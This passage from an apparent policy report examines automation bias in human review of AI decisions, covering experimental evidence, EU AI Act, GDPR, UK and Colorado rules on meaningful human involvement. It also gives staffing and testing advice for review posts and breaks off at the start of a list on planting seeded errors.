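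In a *JAMA* study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found little benefit from explaining an AI's reasoning to clinicians. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure, sometimes with help from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of how such a bias can arise. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk. The researchers hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognise such faulty reasoning. The biased AI reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points without explanations and about 9 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

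The explanations in that study were based on images. Marking part of a chest X-ray can show a clinician what influenced the AI, but the clinician still has to judge whether that part was relevant. A list of the documents behind a benefits ruling might be more useful, because a referee could compare it with the file and notice that a payslip was missing. None of these experiments tested this kind of explanation.

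Changing reviewers' attitudes to AI in advance may not help much either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small mammography study, tested several ways of doing this and found no significant difference between the groups. The radiologists' decisions closely followed the AI's suggestions.

Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the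 others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The heart sound trial gives some reason to think that the light accounted for most of the effect, since a general accuracy figure didn't protect the physicians there and may have misled them. But the light may stay green if the other models share the first one's mistake, and a reviewer might then check that output less carefully than if there had been no light.

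The deployer can also withhold doubtful answers. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that were especially likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that hiding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. On the earlier figures, that would prevent one or two of the roughly three misled diagnoses in every 200 scans. The estimate comes from a statistical model, not from observing clinicians who worked with those outputs hidden. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), found that hiding poor predictions is more useful when the person is better than the AI at the task, and that showing every prediction is more useful when the AI is better.

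### What the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't

The best-known evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which calls about suspected child abuse and neglect the county should investigate, and software uses county records to give each call a risk score from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined calls for which a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate the score. They worked out the correct score for each call and compared it with the score the screeners had seen and the decision they had made.

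The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the screeners were doing their actual jobs and their decisions involved real families, this is valuable evidence that people can use an AI's advice and still notice some of its mistakes.

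The screeners had more information than the physicians in the experiments. They had details of the allegation from the call and could look up the family's history, so a score that was far too low would conflict with what they had learned. The physicians classifying heart sounds had only the recording, its visual display and a few basic facts such as the patient's age group and sex. Those treating imaginary patients had only the AI's label and the outcomes of their own decisions.

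Screeners could notice the fault in Allegheny because it produced scores that didn't match the county's own records. If the records themselves were biased, for example because the county had investigated poor families more often, the score would match the file and the screener would have less reason to object. The researchers also compared the screeners' decisions with corrected scores, which are still only predictions about what will happen to a child.

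### Errors that are visible on the page

A reviewer can spot an error without outside information if the output plainly contradicts the evidence. Goulas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Some saw a harsh mark of 5 and could easily have worked out the fair mark, 8, from the list of correct answers. Even so, their marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.59 points from it when they thought an AI had. The reported 22% increase in the gap is based on a statistical estimate of the difference, 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

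The teachers in this experiment also stayed close to a wrong mark when it came from a colleague, although people sometimes cite the experiment as proof of deference to machines. Most of the gap between their marks and the fair mark appeared without any mention of AI. The experiment can't show how much of that gap came from anchoring, because nobody marked the same work without a suggested score, and some teachers may have had their own reasons for giving less than 8. It does suggest that a first answer would still influence a reviewer if it came from a human assistant instead of an AI.

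The teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand more often, even though they generally rated the AI less favourably than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of this effect to how teachers perceived the AI's ability and responsibility. But the teachers' opinions don't easily explain the effect, because one would expect lower ratings to lead to more corrections.

Reviewers have more trouble noticing an omission than a wrong mark. The mammogram readers could examine and dismiss each false mark, but nothing drew their attention to an unmarked cancer. They spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, so they spent the least time on the images where they had to find any cancer without help. A benefits referee faces the same problem when a draft ruling leaves out a document.

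### Expertise and self-confidence

Experience helps, but how much it helps varies from study to study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI pointed to an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated seven of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 without the AI. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

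The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune, and other results suggest that they aren't. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study misjudged most of the wrongly labelled mammograms, and automation bias affected clinicians of every level in the knee study. The readers in the NHS study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers when the AI missed them. Experts may be better at dismissing a false finding than at catching one the AI missed, which would fit the results for both the brain scans and the NHS mammograms.

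Expertise in the subject also differs from familiarity with technology. The teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh marks were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. An employer might easily choose people like them to supervise a new AI system, because they would be the most willing to use it.

Some people make the opposite mistake and rely too little on the AI. Fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment would often have done better if they had followed its estimate, and they didn't mostly because they overestimated their own knowledge. They gave the AI's information about the right weight but gave their own too much, and at least 7.7% of their mistakes came from combining the two badly. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgements.

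In the heart sound trial, physicians lost confidence in judgements that were still good, whereas the fact-checkers were too confident in judgements that were often poor. An employer who tells all its reviewers to trust themselves more, or less, will therefore make some of them worse at reviewing. Each reviewer needs feedback on how often they are right when they disagree with the AI.

### Time to use the evidence

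Experiments with countdowns found that hurried reviewers tend to give the AI's answer more weight. The heart sound trial removed the hurry. Physicians had unlimited replays, no quota and no manager to fear, but in the last block they still accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that working conditions decide whether review works.

Supporters of that view can reply that reviewers also need accurate knowledge of the system, which the physicians lacked. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate, and the physicians had no independent test results to check its recommendations against. The reply is reasonable, but it means an employer can't fix review just by allowing more time per case. Someone also has to tell reviewers when the AI's performance changes and give them evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

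That evidence is useful only if reviewers have time to look at it. The Allegheny screeners could compare the score with the call and the family's records. A screener with 72 seconds per call might have time to read little more than the score, and would then be almost as dependent on the software as the physicians who had only a label to judge by.

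## What the law requires when it says reviewers need the necessary support

The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to give the people overseeing it "the necessary support", but it doesn't define the phrase. An employer could take it to mean a login and a manual, or enough time to open every file. Under data protection law, the question is instead whether a person really took part in a decision, and new rules in Colorado treat a reviewer's time as evidence.

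| Rule | Applies from | What follows if review is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The deployer is in breach and risks a fine |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | The decision counts as solely automated, which is lawful only in limited cases |
| UK rules on automated decisions | 5 February 2026 | The decision counts as solely automated, which requires safeguards |
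| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | The law covers the tool, so the employer owes notices and, on request, a human review |

### How the AI Act divides the job

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

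- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt or stop the system.

The provider can build some oversight measures into the product and leave others to the deployer.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise "its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 26*, includes a non-binding summary that mentions only "competent human oversight", not support.

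The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and the working environment, and chooses and trains the reviewers. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. A company that sells benefits software must help reviewers stay aware of the bias, but it can't control whether they are given the 300 files to review.

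Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this duty as a notification requirement, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, providers should have to check whether their measures work. Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring and lending experiment gives this argument some support, since warning professionals about the biased AI didn't stop it from influencing their choices.

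They also argue that deployers must make reviewers aware of automation bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. They call this reading plausible, which seems right. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, but its purpose is to make the same oversight work. Another problem is that the Act names only one bias, over-reliance. A provider could therefore protect itself by designing a system that encourages too many overrides, while the deployer and the people affected would suffer from the extra mistakes.

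### What "support" adds to competence, training and authority

The Act doesn't define "support", and Recitals 73 and 91, the introductory passages that explain the oversight duties, mention competence, training and authority but not support. The drafting history is more useful. In 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed requiring only those three. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that overseers should also have "the necessary resources" to supervise the system effectively. The final text has the Council's three requirements plus "the necessary support", which looks like a compromise.

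Standards and guidelines may not settle the meaning either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that many of them were still in development when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Under Article 40, a system that follows an official standard is presumed to meet requirements such as Article 14, but this presumption doesn't cover the deployer's staffing. The Act also tells the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 25, among other subjects, but doesn't specifically mention Article 26. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and ideally to cover deployers too, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

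A court would therefore have to interpret Article 26 from its wording, context and purpose, and EU courts usually avoid interpretations that make a word redundant. Competence and training concern what reviewers know and can do, and authority concerns what they are allowed to do, so support must mean something else that they need from the organisation.

#### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, support means tools and documents, such as a working interface, access to the file, the provider's instructions and someone to call when the system fails. Three arguments favour this reading. First, Parliament asked for the word "resources" in the support requirement, but the final wording leaves it out. Second, paragraph 3 leaves resources to the deployer. Third, the EU usually regulates working time explicitly, as it does with maximum driving hours for lorry drivers.

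But this reading makes the phrase nearly redundant, because Articles 13 and 14 already require the provider to supply the instructions and a suitable interface. Support must also be necessary for some purpose, and the obvious one is effective oversight. Paragraph 3 protects deployers' freedom to decide how to organise oversight, but nothing in it suggests that they can organise it so badly that it can't work.

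#### Time, staffing and protection from reprisal

The broad reading adds time, staffing and protection from reprisal, and the case for each is different.

The case for counting time as necessary support is the strongest. The hypothetical reviewer with 300 outputs a day has 72 seconds for a file that takes six minutes to check. Even a competent, well-trained reviewer with excellent software and the freedom to override outputs would have no way of knowing which ones to override. If support excluded time, a deployer could comply with Article 26(2) while making oversight impossible. The Act doesn't set a number of minutes, though, and a better tool might cut the check from six minutes to three.

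A deployer could give reviewers enough time without hiring more people, by slowing the AI down, buying better tools or having people review fewer outputs. Reviewing fewer outputs seems to be allowed because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and disregard its output in any particular situation, but doesn't generally require a person to check every output. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, selective review could satisfy the Act, but it may conflict with data protection law.

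Protection from reprisal could come under either "authority" or "support". A Polish job-centre clerk whose manager forbade overrides had no real authority, even if the official rules allowed them. A clerk who only feared a bad appraisal had the authority but needed backing to use it, which is an ordinary meaning of support. However, the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to anyone who reports a breach of it, so a court might infer that lawmakers would have mentioned reviewers who override the AI if they had wanted to protect them too.

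The broad reading is more convincing overall, at least as it applies to time. A deployer could still defend a volume target that gives reviewers enough time for a full check, but would struggle to defend one that reviewers can meet only by skipping that check.

A regulator might not need to settle what "support" means, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. If the instructions said that the reviewer must read the original documents and should allow six minutes for this, a deployer that allowed 72 seconds would breach them. But providers have little commercial reason to include such an instruction, because a slow check makes the product look like worse value.

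### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Article 26(2) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it along with the other high-risk obligations. According to the law firm White & Case, these obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, public services and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Cooley (2026), another law firm, says the stand-alone rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

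Systems intended for public authorities have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030 according to Cooley. The original Act set that date for systems already on the market, so an agency that buys a new one might not get the extra time. Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. So an employer still using an old, unchanged hiring tool in 2029 might owe its reviewers no support under the Act.

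A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though it is used in a listed field such as education or credit. One ground is that the system looks for patterns in decisions people have already made and isn't meant to replace or influence their assessment "without proper human review". A promise of human review can therefore help exempt a system from the rules that would have supported the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system too, and that no authority checks the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and Cooley reports that providers who use it must still register the system.

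### The GDPR asks who really decided

The AI Act will make a lack of support a breach in itself. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, poor review instead changes the decision's legal status. If the reviewer only confirms what the system produced, the decision counts as solely automated, and an organisation may make it only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents.

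The European data protection authorities' guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. They don't set a minimum time. But someone with 72 seconds for a six-minute file can't consider all the relevant data, so the guidelines rule out that workload more clearly than the AI Act does. (The Dutch regulator and the EDPS have published more practical advice on how to organise review.)

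#### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A bank in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court considered how much the score influenced the decision as well as who formally made it. A German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

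Part of the Court's reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have used the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could comply with Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. On their reading of *SCHUFA*, this is possible even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. The conclusion is sound, but the judgment doesn't establish how much independent work a reviewer must do for a decision not to count as automated. A loan officer could read every file in full and still agree with an accurate score 97% of the time, and the pattern of decisions would look much like the one in *SCHUFA*.

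#### National courts on token review

National courts have also examined how much human reviewers contributed to decisions. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff, and not just its software, had decided to deactivate the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for several drivers because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to explain what its reviewers did.

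Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar approach in December 2023 to the employment service's profiling algorithm, which officials had described as a "second opinion". A lower court had cleared the system because advisers made the final decision. The higher court sent the case back because the lower court first had to establish how far the algorithm's result determined what the advisers did.

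These rulings complicate selective review. If an agency lets 240 of 300 benefit decisions take effect unread, those 240 are solely automated, so the agency needs an Article 22 exception. Sending every proposed refusal to a person would reduce the risk, although granting a claim also has legal effects.

### The UK's new rules

The UK has kept a similar test but made it easier for organisations to automate decisions openly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

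This removes one reason for what Wagner calls quasi-automation, because an organisation that may lawfully automate a decision has less need to hire someone to sign it. But the organisation must then offer the safeguards, and many employers don't seem to realise that they are automating decisions. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise "real influence" on the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In March 2026, the ICO reported that most employers it examined in recruitment thought their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed that people were meaningfully involved, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

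That mistake can mean that no one properly considers an application, and that an employer who believes a recruiter made the decision has no reason to tell the applicant that they can contest an automated one.

UK law doesn't specify how long a review should take. The ICO's draft guidance would require reviewers to consider each person's data, which implies that they need enough time to read it. This is the regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree.

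### Colorado treats time as evidence

Colorado comes closest to regulating the reviewer's time directly. Its SB 26-189 covers automated tools that affect decisions in hiring, lending, housing, insurance, public benefits and some other fields. The law applies if a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In August the state consulted on two tests for material influence. One of them would make it easier for employers to argue that the law did not cover their tools, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026).

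The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main passages on hiring. Rule 6.2 presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. Under Rule 6.3, the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including that they:

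- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out their own review.

It also helps if the employer can show that it made a decision that went against the AI's output.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores mattered, but the manager can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

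The presumption fits the experiments in which people moved towards an AI's answer after seeing it, but it is arguably too easy to rebut. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study could have met much of Colorado's test, yet they misjudged most of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The evidence of disagreement is also weak, because one rejected recommendation shows that a recruiter could disagree but not that the recruiter read the other applications. An employer could also easily collect a few token overrides.

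An employer that can't rebut the presumption must treat the decision as one that AI influenced, but it hasn't broken the law for that reason alone. It must give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days and, if the candidate asks for a human review, complete it within 45 days without help from AI. Colorado therefore doesn't require employers to give the first reviewer enough time, but those that don't will find it harder to avoid the law's duties.

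#### Review on request

The August draft also set standards for the later review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required employers to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from steering by senior management. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The employer would have had to keep a record of when the review took place, what evidence the reviewer had, and the written reasons for approving, modifying or overriding the output.

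These are unusually direct answers to the problems of fear and one-sided blame. But the department revised its proposals before adopting them, so the draft is not a reliable guide to what employers are now required to do.

The draft also shows how little a "meaningful" review can involve. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, but doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. Consumers had a right to a review only to the extent that it was commercially reasonable, which depended partly on its cost and on whether qualified reviewers were available. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the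 adopted rules also set out when a company can decline a request for review. The EU's Article 26(2) makes no explicit allowance for cost.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved, which Zweifel-Keegan says requires three things. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Time isn't one of the conditions, but a reviewer without time to read the other information would fail the second.

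### What a regulator could enforce now

As of early December 2026, data protection law is the main tool available. If an EU or UK authority found that reviewers had 72 seconds for files that take six minutes to review, it could treat their decisions as solely automated and ask what made them lawful. Breaches of Article 22 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU rules may change, since White & Case reports that lawmakers are still negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

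In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and Staney notes that companies will have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this plan isn't binding and that the phrase is undefined.

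A court case could delay enforcement further. According to the National Law Review, a federal court suspended enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI law on 27 April 2026 after the AI company xAI challenged it. The state then replaced that law and dropped the duties central to xAI's case, but Staney reports that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

Proof will be a problem everywhere. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, and that re-enacting an organisation's review process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They suggest that experts could instead look at the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps could settle extreme cases, such as a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim and so could not have read the patient's file. They are much less useful when a reviewer kept a file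 open for six minutes, because they don't show what the reviewer was doing. Article 26(6) will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs may record only when the AI produced its answer, not when anyone opened the file.

The meaning of "necessary support" will remain untested until at least December 2027. After that, a deployer that breaches Article 26 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined. Impossible workloads should be the easiest cases to decide. A court's decision is harder to predict when a reviewer has four minutes for a file that needs six, or has enough time but a bonus that depends on speed. Reviewers could raise these questions themselves, because the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority.

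## How to staff, equip and test a review post

The EU AI Act leaves deployers to work out what support their reviewers need, but two European privacy regulators have published advice detailed enough to use in planning a reviewer's job. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), issued guidance on human intervention in July 2025, and the EDPS published a list of about 40 controls for EU institutions in May 2026. Both publications are advisory. The AP calls its guidance educational in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and the EDPS says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* that it didn't design the list as a formal compliance test.

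### What the two regulators recommend

The Dutch guidance consists of examples and questions, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) on the government website Digital Government. The final text calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override decisions and monitoring of override rates, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

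The AP had published its questions in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). On workload, it asked how long reviewers usually have for an output, whether that time suits the decision, how many outputs they assess a day and whether they have a daily minimum. It said there is no ideal time per case because the right amount depends on the context, and suggested estimating it by working through the process several times with reviewers. On authority, it asked how often reviewers go against the algorithm, what obstacles they face in doing so and whether they suffer for it.

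Under the heading "support", the draft also covers confidential advisers, mental support and help from colleagues. The AP was writing about the GDPR and dealt with time separately, so an employer who took this section as the meaning of "necessary support" in the AI Act could hire a counsellor and still give reviewers 72 seconds per file. The AP's questions on workload, authority and support together come closer to what the AI Act seems to require.

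The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and cool-down periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. More than one person should independently check decisions with serious consequences, and reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Employers should also test reviewers regularly without the AI, insert artificial anomalies and audit a set share of the decision logs, such as 10%.

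The AP asks about minimum quotas because quotas can make reviewers hurry. The EDPS wants a maximum caseload so that managers can't overload reviewers. Neither regulator gives a number. A maximum also needs a rule for handling extra cases, or managers will raise it.

Advisory guidance can still affect how a regulator treats an organisation. In August 2025 the AP asked the Dutch tax authority to review more than 100 tools that select cases for extra attention. The tax authority had reported human involvement for over three-quarters of these tools, and in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) the AP told it to establish whether that involvement was meaningful. Citing the July guidance, the AP warned that time pressure could weaken an employee's contribution so much that the decision counted as solely automated.

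### How well the evidence supports each measure

The EDPS does not rank its controls by evidence. The ratings below rest mainly on the experiments described in earlier sections.

| Measure | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum quota per shift | Plausible | Short deadlines made people rely more on AI in several experiments, but none tested a daily limit |
| No other tasks during review | Tested in a simulator | People noticed automation failures much better when monitoring was their only task |
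| Rest periods | Plausible | Attention fades on long watches, but the AI experiments did not test breaks |
| Two independent reviewers | Plausible | A second person may catch what the first misses, or may leave the work to the first |
| Power to stop the system | Untested | It helps only if reviewers notice that something has gone wrong |
| Practice without the AI | Untested | Skills may fade without practice, but researchers who recommend this have not tested it |
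| Seeded errors | Tested for measuring review, plausible for improving it | They reveal misses directly, and programmers caught more errors after seeing their results |
| Sampled logs | Plausible | A random sample reveals common errors, but auditors also make mistakes |

No months-long trial in a real review job has tested any of these measures. An employer could reasonably adopt the cheap ones anyway, but should measure whether the expensive ones work.

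#### Two reviewers

The EDPS's earlier *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which contains the Robodebt and VioGén examples, describes two ways to use a second reviewer. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision. In a parallel check, neither knows what the other decided, so the first judgement can't influence the second.

Suppose two reviewers each catch half the errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can object, they catch 75% of errors but wrongly reject almost 10% of correct outputs. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both may overlook a payslip that the AI's draft leaves out. The EDPS also asks for a documented way to break ties, which matters because most objections will come from only one reviewer.

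The employer also has to decide which cases need two reviewers. The EDPS recommends two for decisions "with legal effects" or a high impact on people's rights. Taken literally, that covers almost every benefits decision, so 300 files would need 600 checks, 60 hours of work and ten reviewers. An agency would probably have to reserve the second check for the most serious cases, such as withdrawing someone's only income.

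#### Power to stop the system

*Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by the advocacy groups Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, similarly argues that whoever oversees a public benefits system needs actual power to change, suspend or end its use. It also notes that there is little research or guidance on what oversight should look like.

A stop button is of little use if the office can't work without the AI. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to decide a benefits case unaided. Five reviewers working six hours each could then decide only 90 cases a day, leaving 210 of the usual 300 waiting. A reviewer who knew this would hesitate to stop the system over a suspicion. The ICO's *Human review* suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long to use it while developers fix the problem.

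Staff also need to believe that they are allowed to object. The AP repeats an account from Poland in which a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned job-centre staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. A written right to override would not have undone that warning. The EDPS recommends putting the right to override in the job description and also training senior managers.

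#### Training and practice

Reviewers should see examples of the AI's mistakes before they start, because direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias, as the EDPS notes. The EDPS also recommends telling reviewers which kind of mistake matters more, since a false fraud alert and a missed cancer require different thresholds. For a benefits office, the examples should include missing documents as well as wrong figures, because omissions are harder to notice.

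Regular tests without the AI show whether staff could still do the work if it failed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a hypothetical organisation that catches 91.1% of errors with an automated checker and 50% without it, with a 5% false alarm rate in both cases. Testing only with the checker would miss how much the organisation depends on it. To catch 90% of errors unaided, its staff would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9 instead of 1.6. One practice day a month seems unlikely to close a gap that large, but tests without the checker would reveal it.

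### Staffing 300 checks a day

Fully checking all 300 outputs in the running example takes 30 hours, or five reviewers on duty for six hours each. If each reviewer is absent one working day in six for leave, sickness and training, the review post needs six employees.

The other measures add to this. Suppose 30 of the 300 decisions are serious enough to need a second reviewer, an auditor fully rechecks 10% of decisions, and the employer seeds two errors a day.

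| Task | Hours per day |
|---|---|
| Full check of 300 outputs | 30 |
| Second review of 30 grave decisions | 3 |
| Full recheck of 30 sampled decisions | 3 |
| Two seeded errors | 0.2 |
| Total | 36.2 |

That work takes six people on duty, or just over seven on the payroll. Reading files takes most of the time, while the seeded errors take only 12 minutes. An employer that can't afford full review can still afford to measure how much its reviewers miss, although someone also has to prepare the errors.

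A team that can check exactly 300 files a day will fall behind in a busy week. If 330 arrive each day for five days, 150 files, or 15 hours of work, will be left over, and the team will never catch up if the volume then returns to 300. Managers will be tempted to ask for faster checks. They could instead keep some spare capacity, slow the AI down or accept a delay, as long as claimants don't depend on a quick decision.

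### What selective review saves and what it gives up

One reviewer can fully check 60 of the 300 files, so checking only 60 takes one post instead of five. The table assumes that 15 outputs are wrong and that the riskiest fifth of the files contains 60% of these errors. It also assumes that a full check catches 80% of the errors in the files it covers and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs.

| Files checked | Reviewers on duty | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly rejected | Files nobody read |
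|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 5 | 12 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 60 riskiest | 1 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 240 |
| 50 riskiest and 10 at random | 1 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 240 |
| 60 at random | 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 240 |

If the employer can rank the files this well, the first reviewer catches 7.2 errors a day and the other four together catch only 4.8 more. Those four also wrongly reject another 4.7 correct outputs, so they barely improve accuracy. If reviewers wrongly rejected more than about 2% of correct outputs, reading the remaining 240 files would create more mistakes than it removed.

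Full review could still be worthwhile, because wrongly refusing someone a benefit may do much more harm than wrongly paying one. A second reviewer could also check each rejection before it took effect. Checking about 18 rejections a day would take less than two hours. But if the employer double-checked only rejections, reviewers might again learn that accepting was the safer choice.

Auditing a sample afterwards is a weak substitute for reviewing the files of the 240 people that nobody reads. The EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by then, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error. It recommends checking a larger share of high-risk or low-confidence decisions and making sure the sample represents different groups.

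### What to measure

An employer can judge a review post reasonably well from the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the time spent on each case, but each can mislead on its own. A reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, or avoid false alarms by accepting everything. An average of six minutes per file could mean six minutes on every file, or one minute on half of them and eleven on the rest. The employer should therefore look at how many checks were too short for anyone to have read the file.

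Reviewers' own confidence is a poor substitute for these figures, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers.

Override rates are easy to collect, and both regulators mention them. The AP sensibly treats them as a starting point for investigation. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), suggests looking for a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing interface when the rate is high.

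The rejection rate should not become a target. Reviewers can meet a minimum by rejecting correct outputs, and once they reached a maximum, they would have to let further errors through.

#### Planting errors

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly. Nuclear operators face simulated emergencies when they requalify, and software engineers plant faults to test their checks, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes. In a benefits office, the employer could do it as follows:

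1. Take past cases whose correct result several experts have agreed on.
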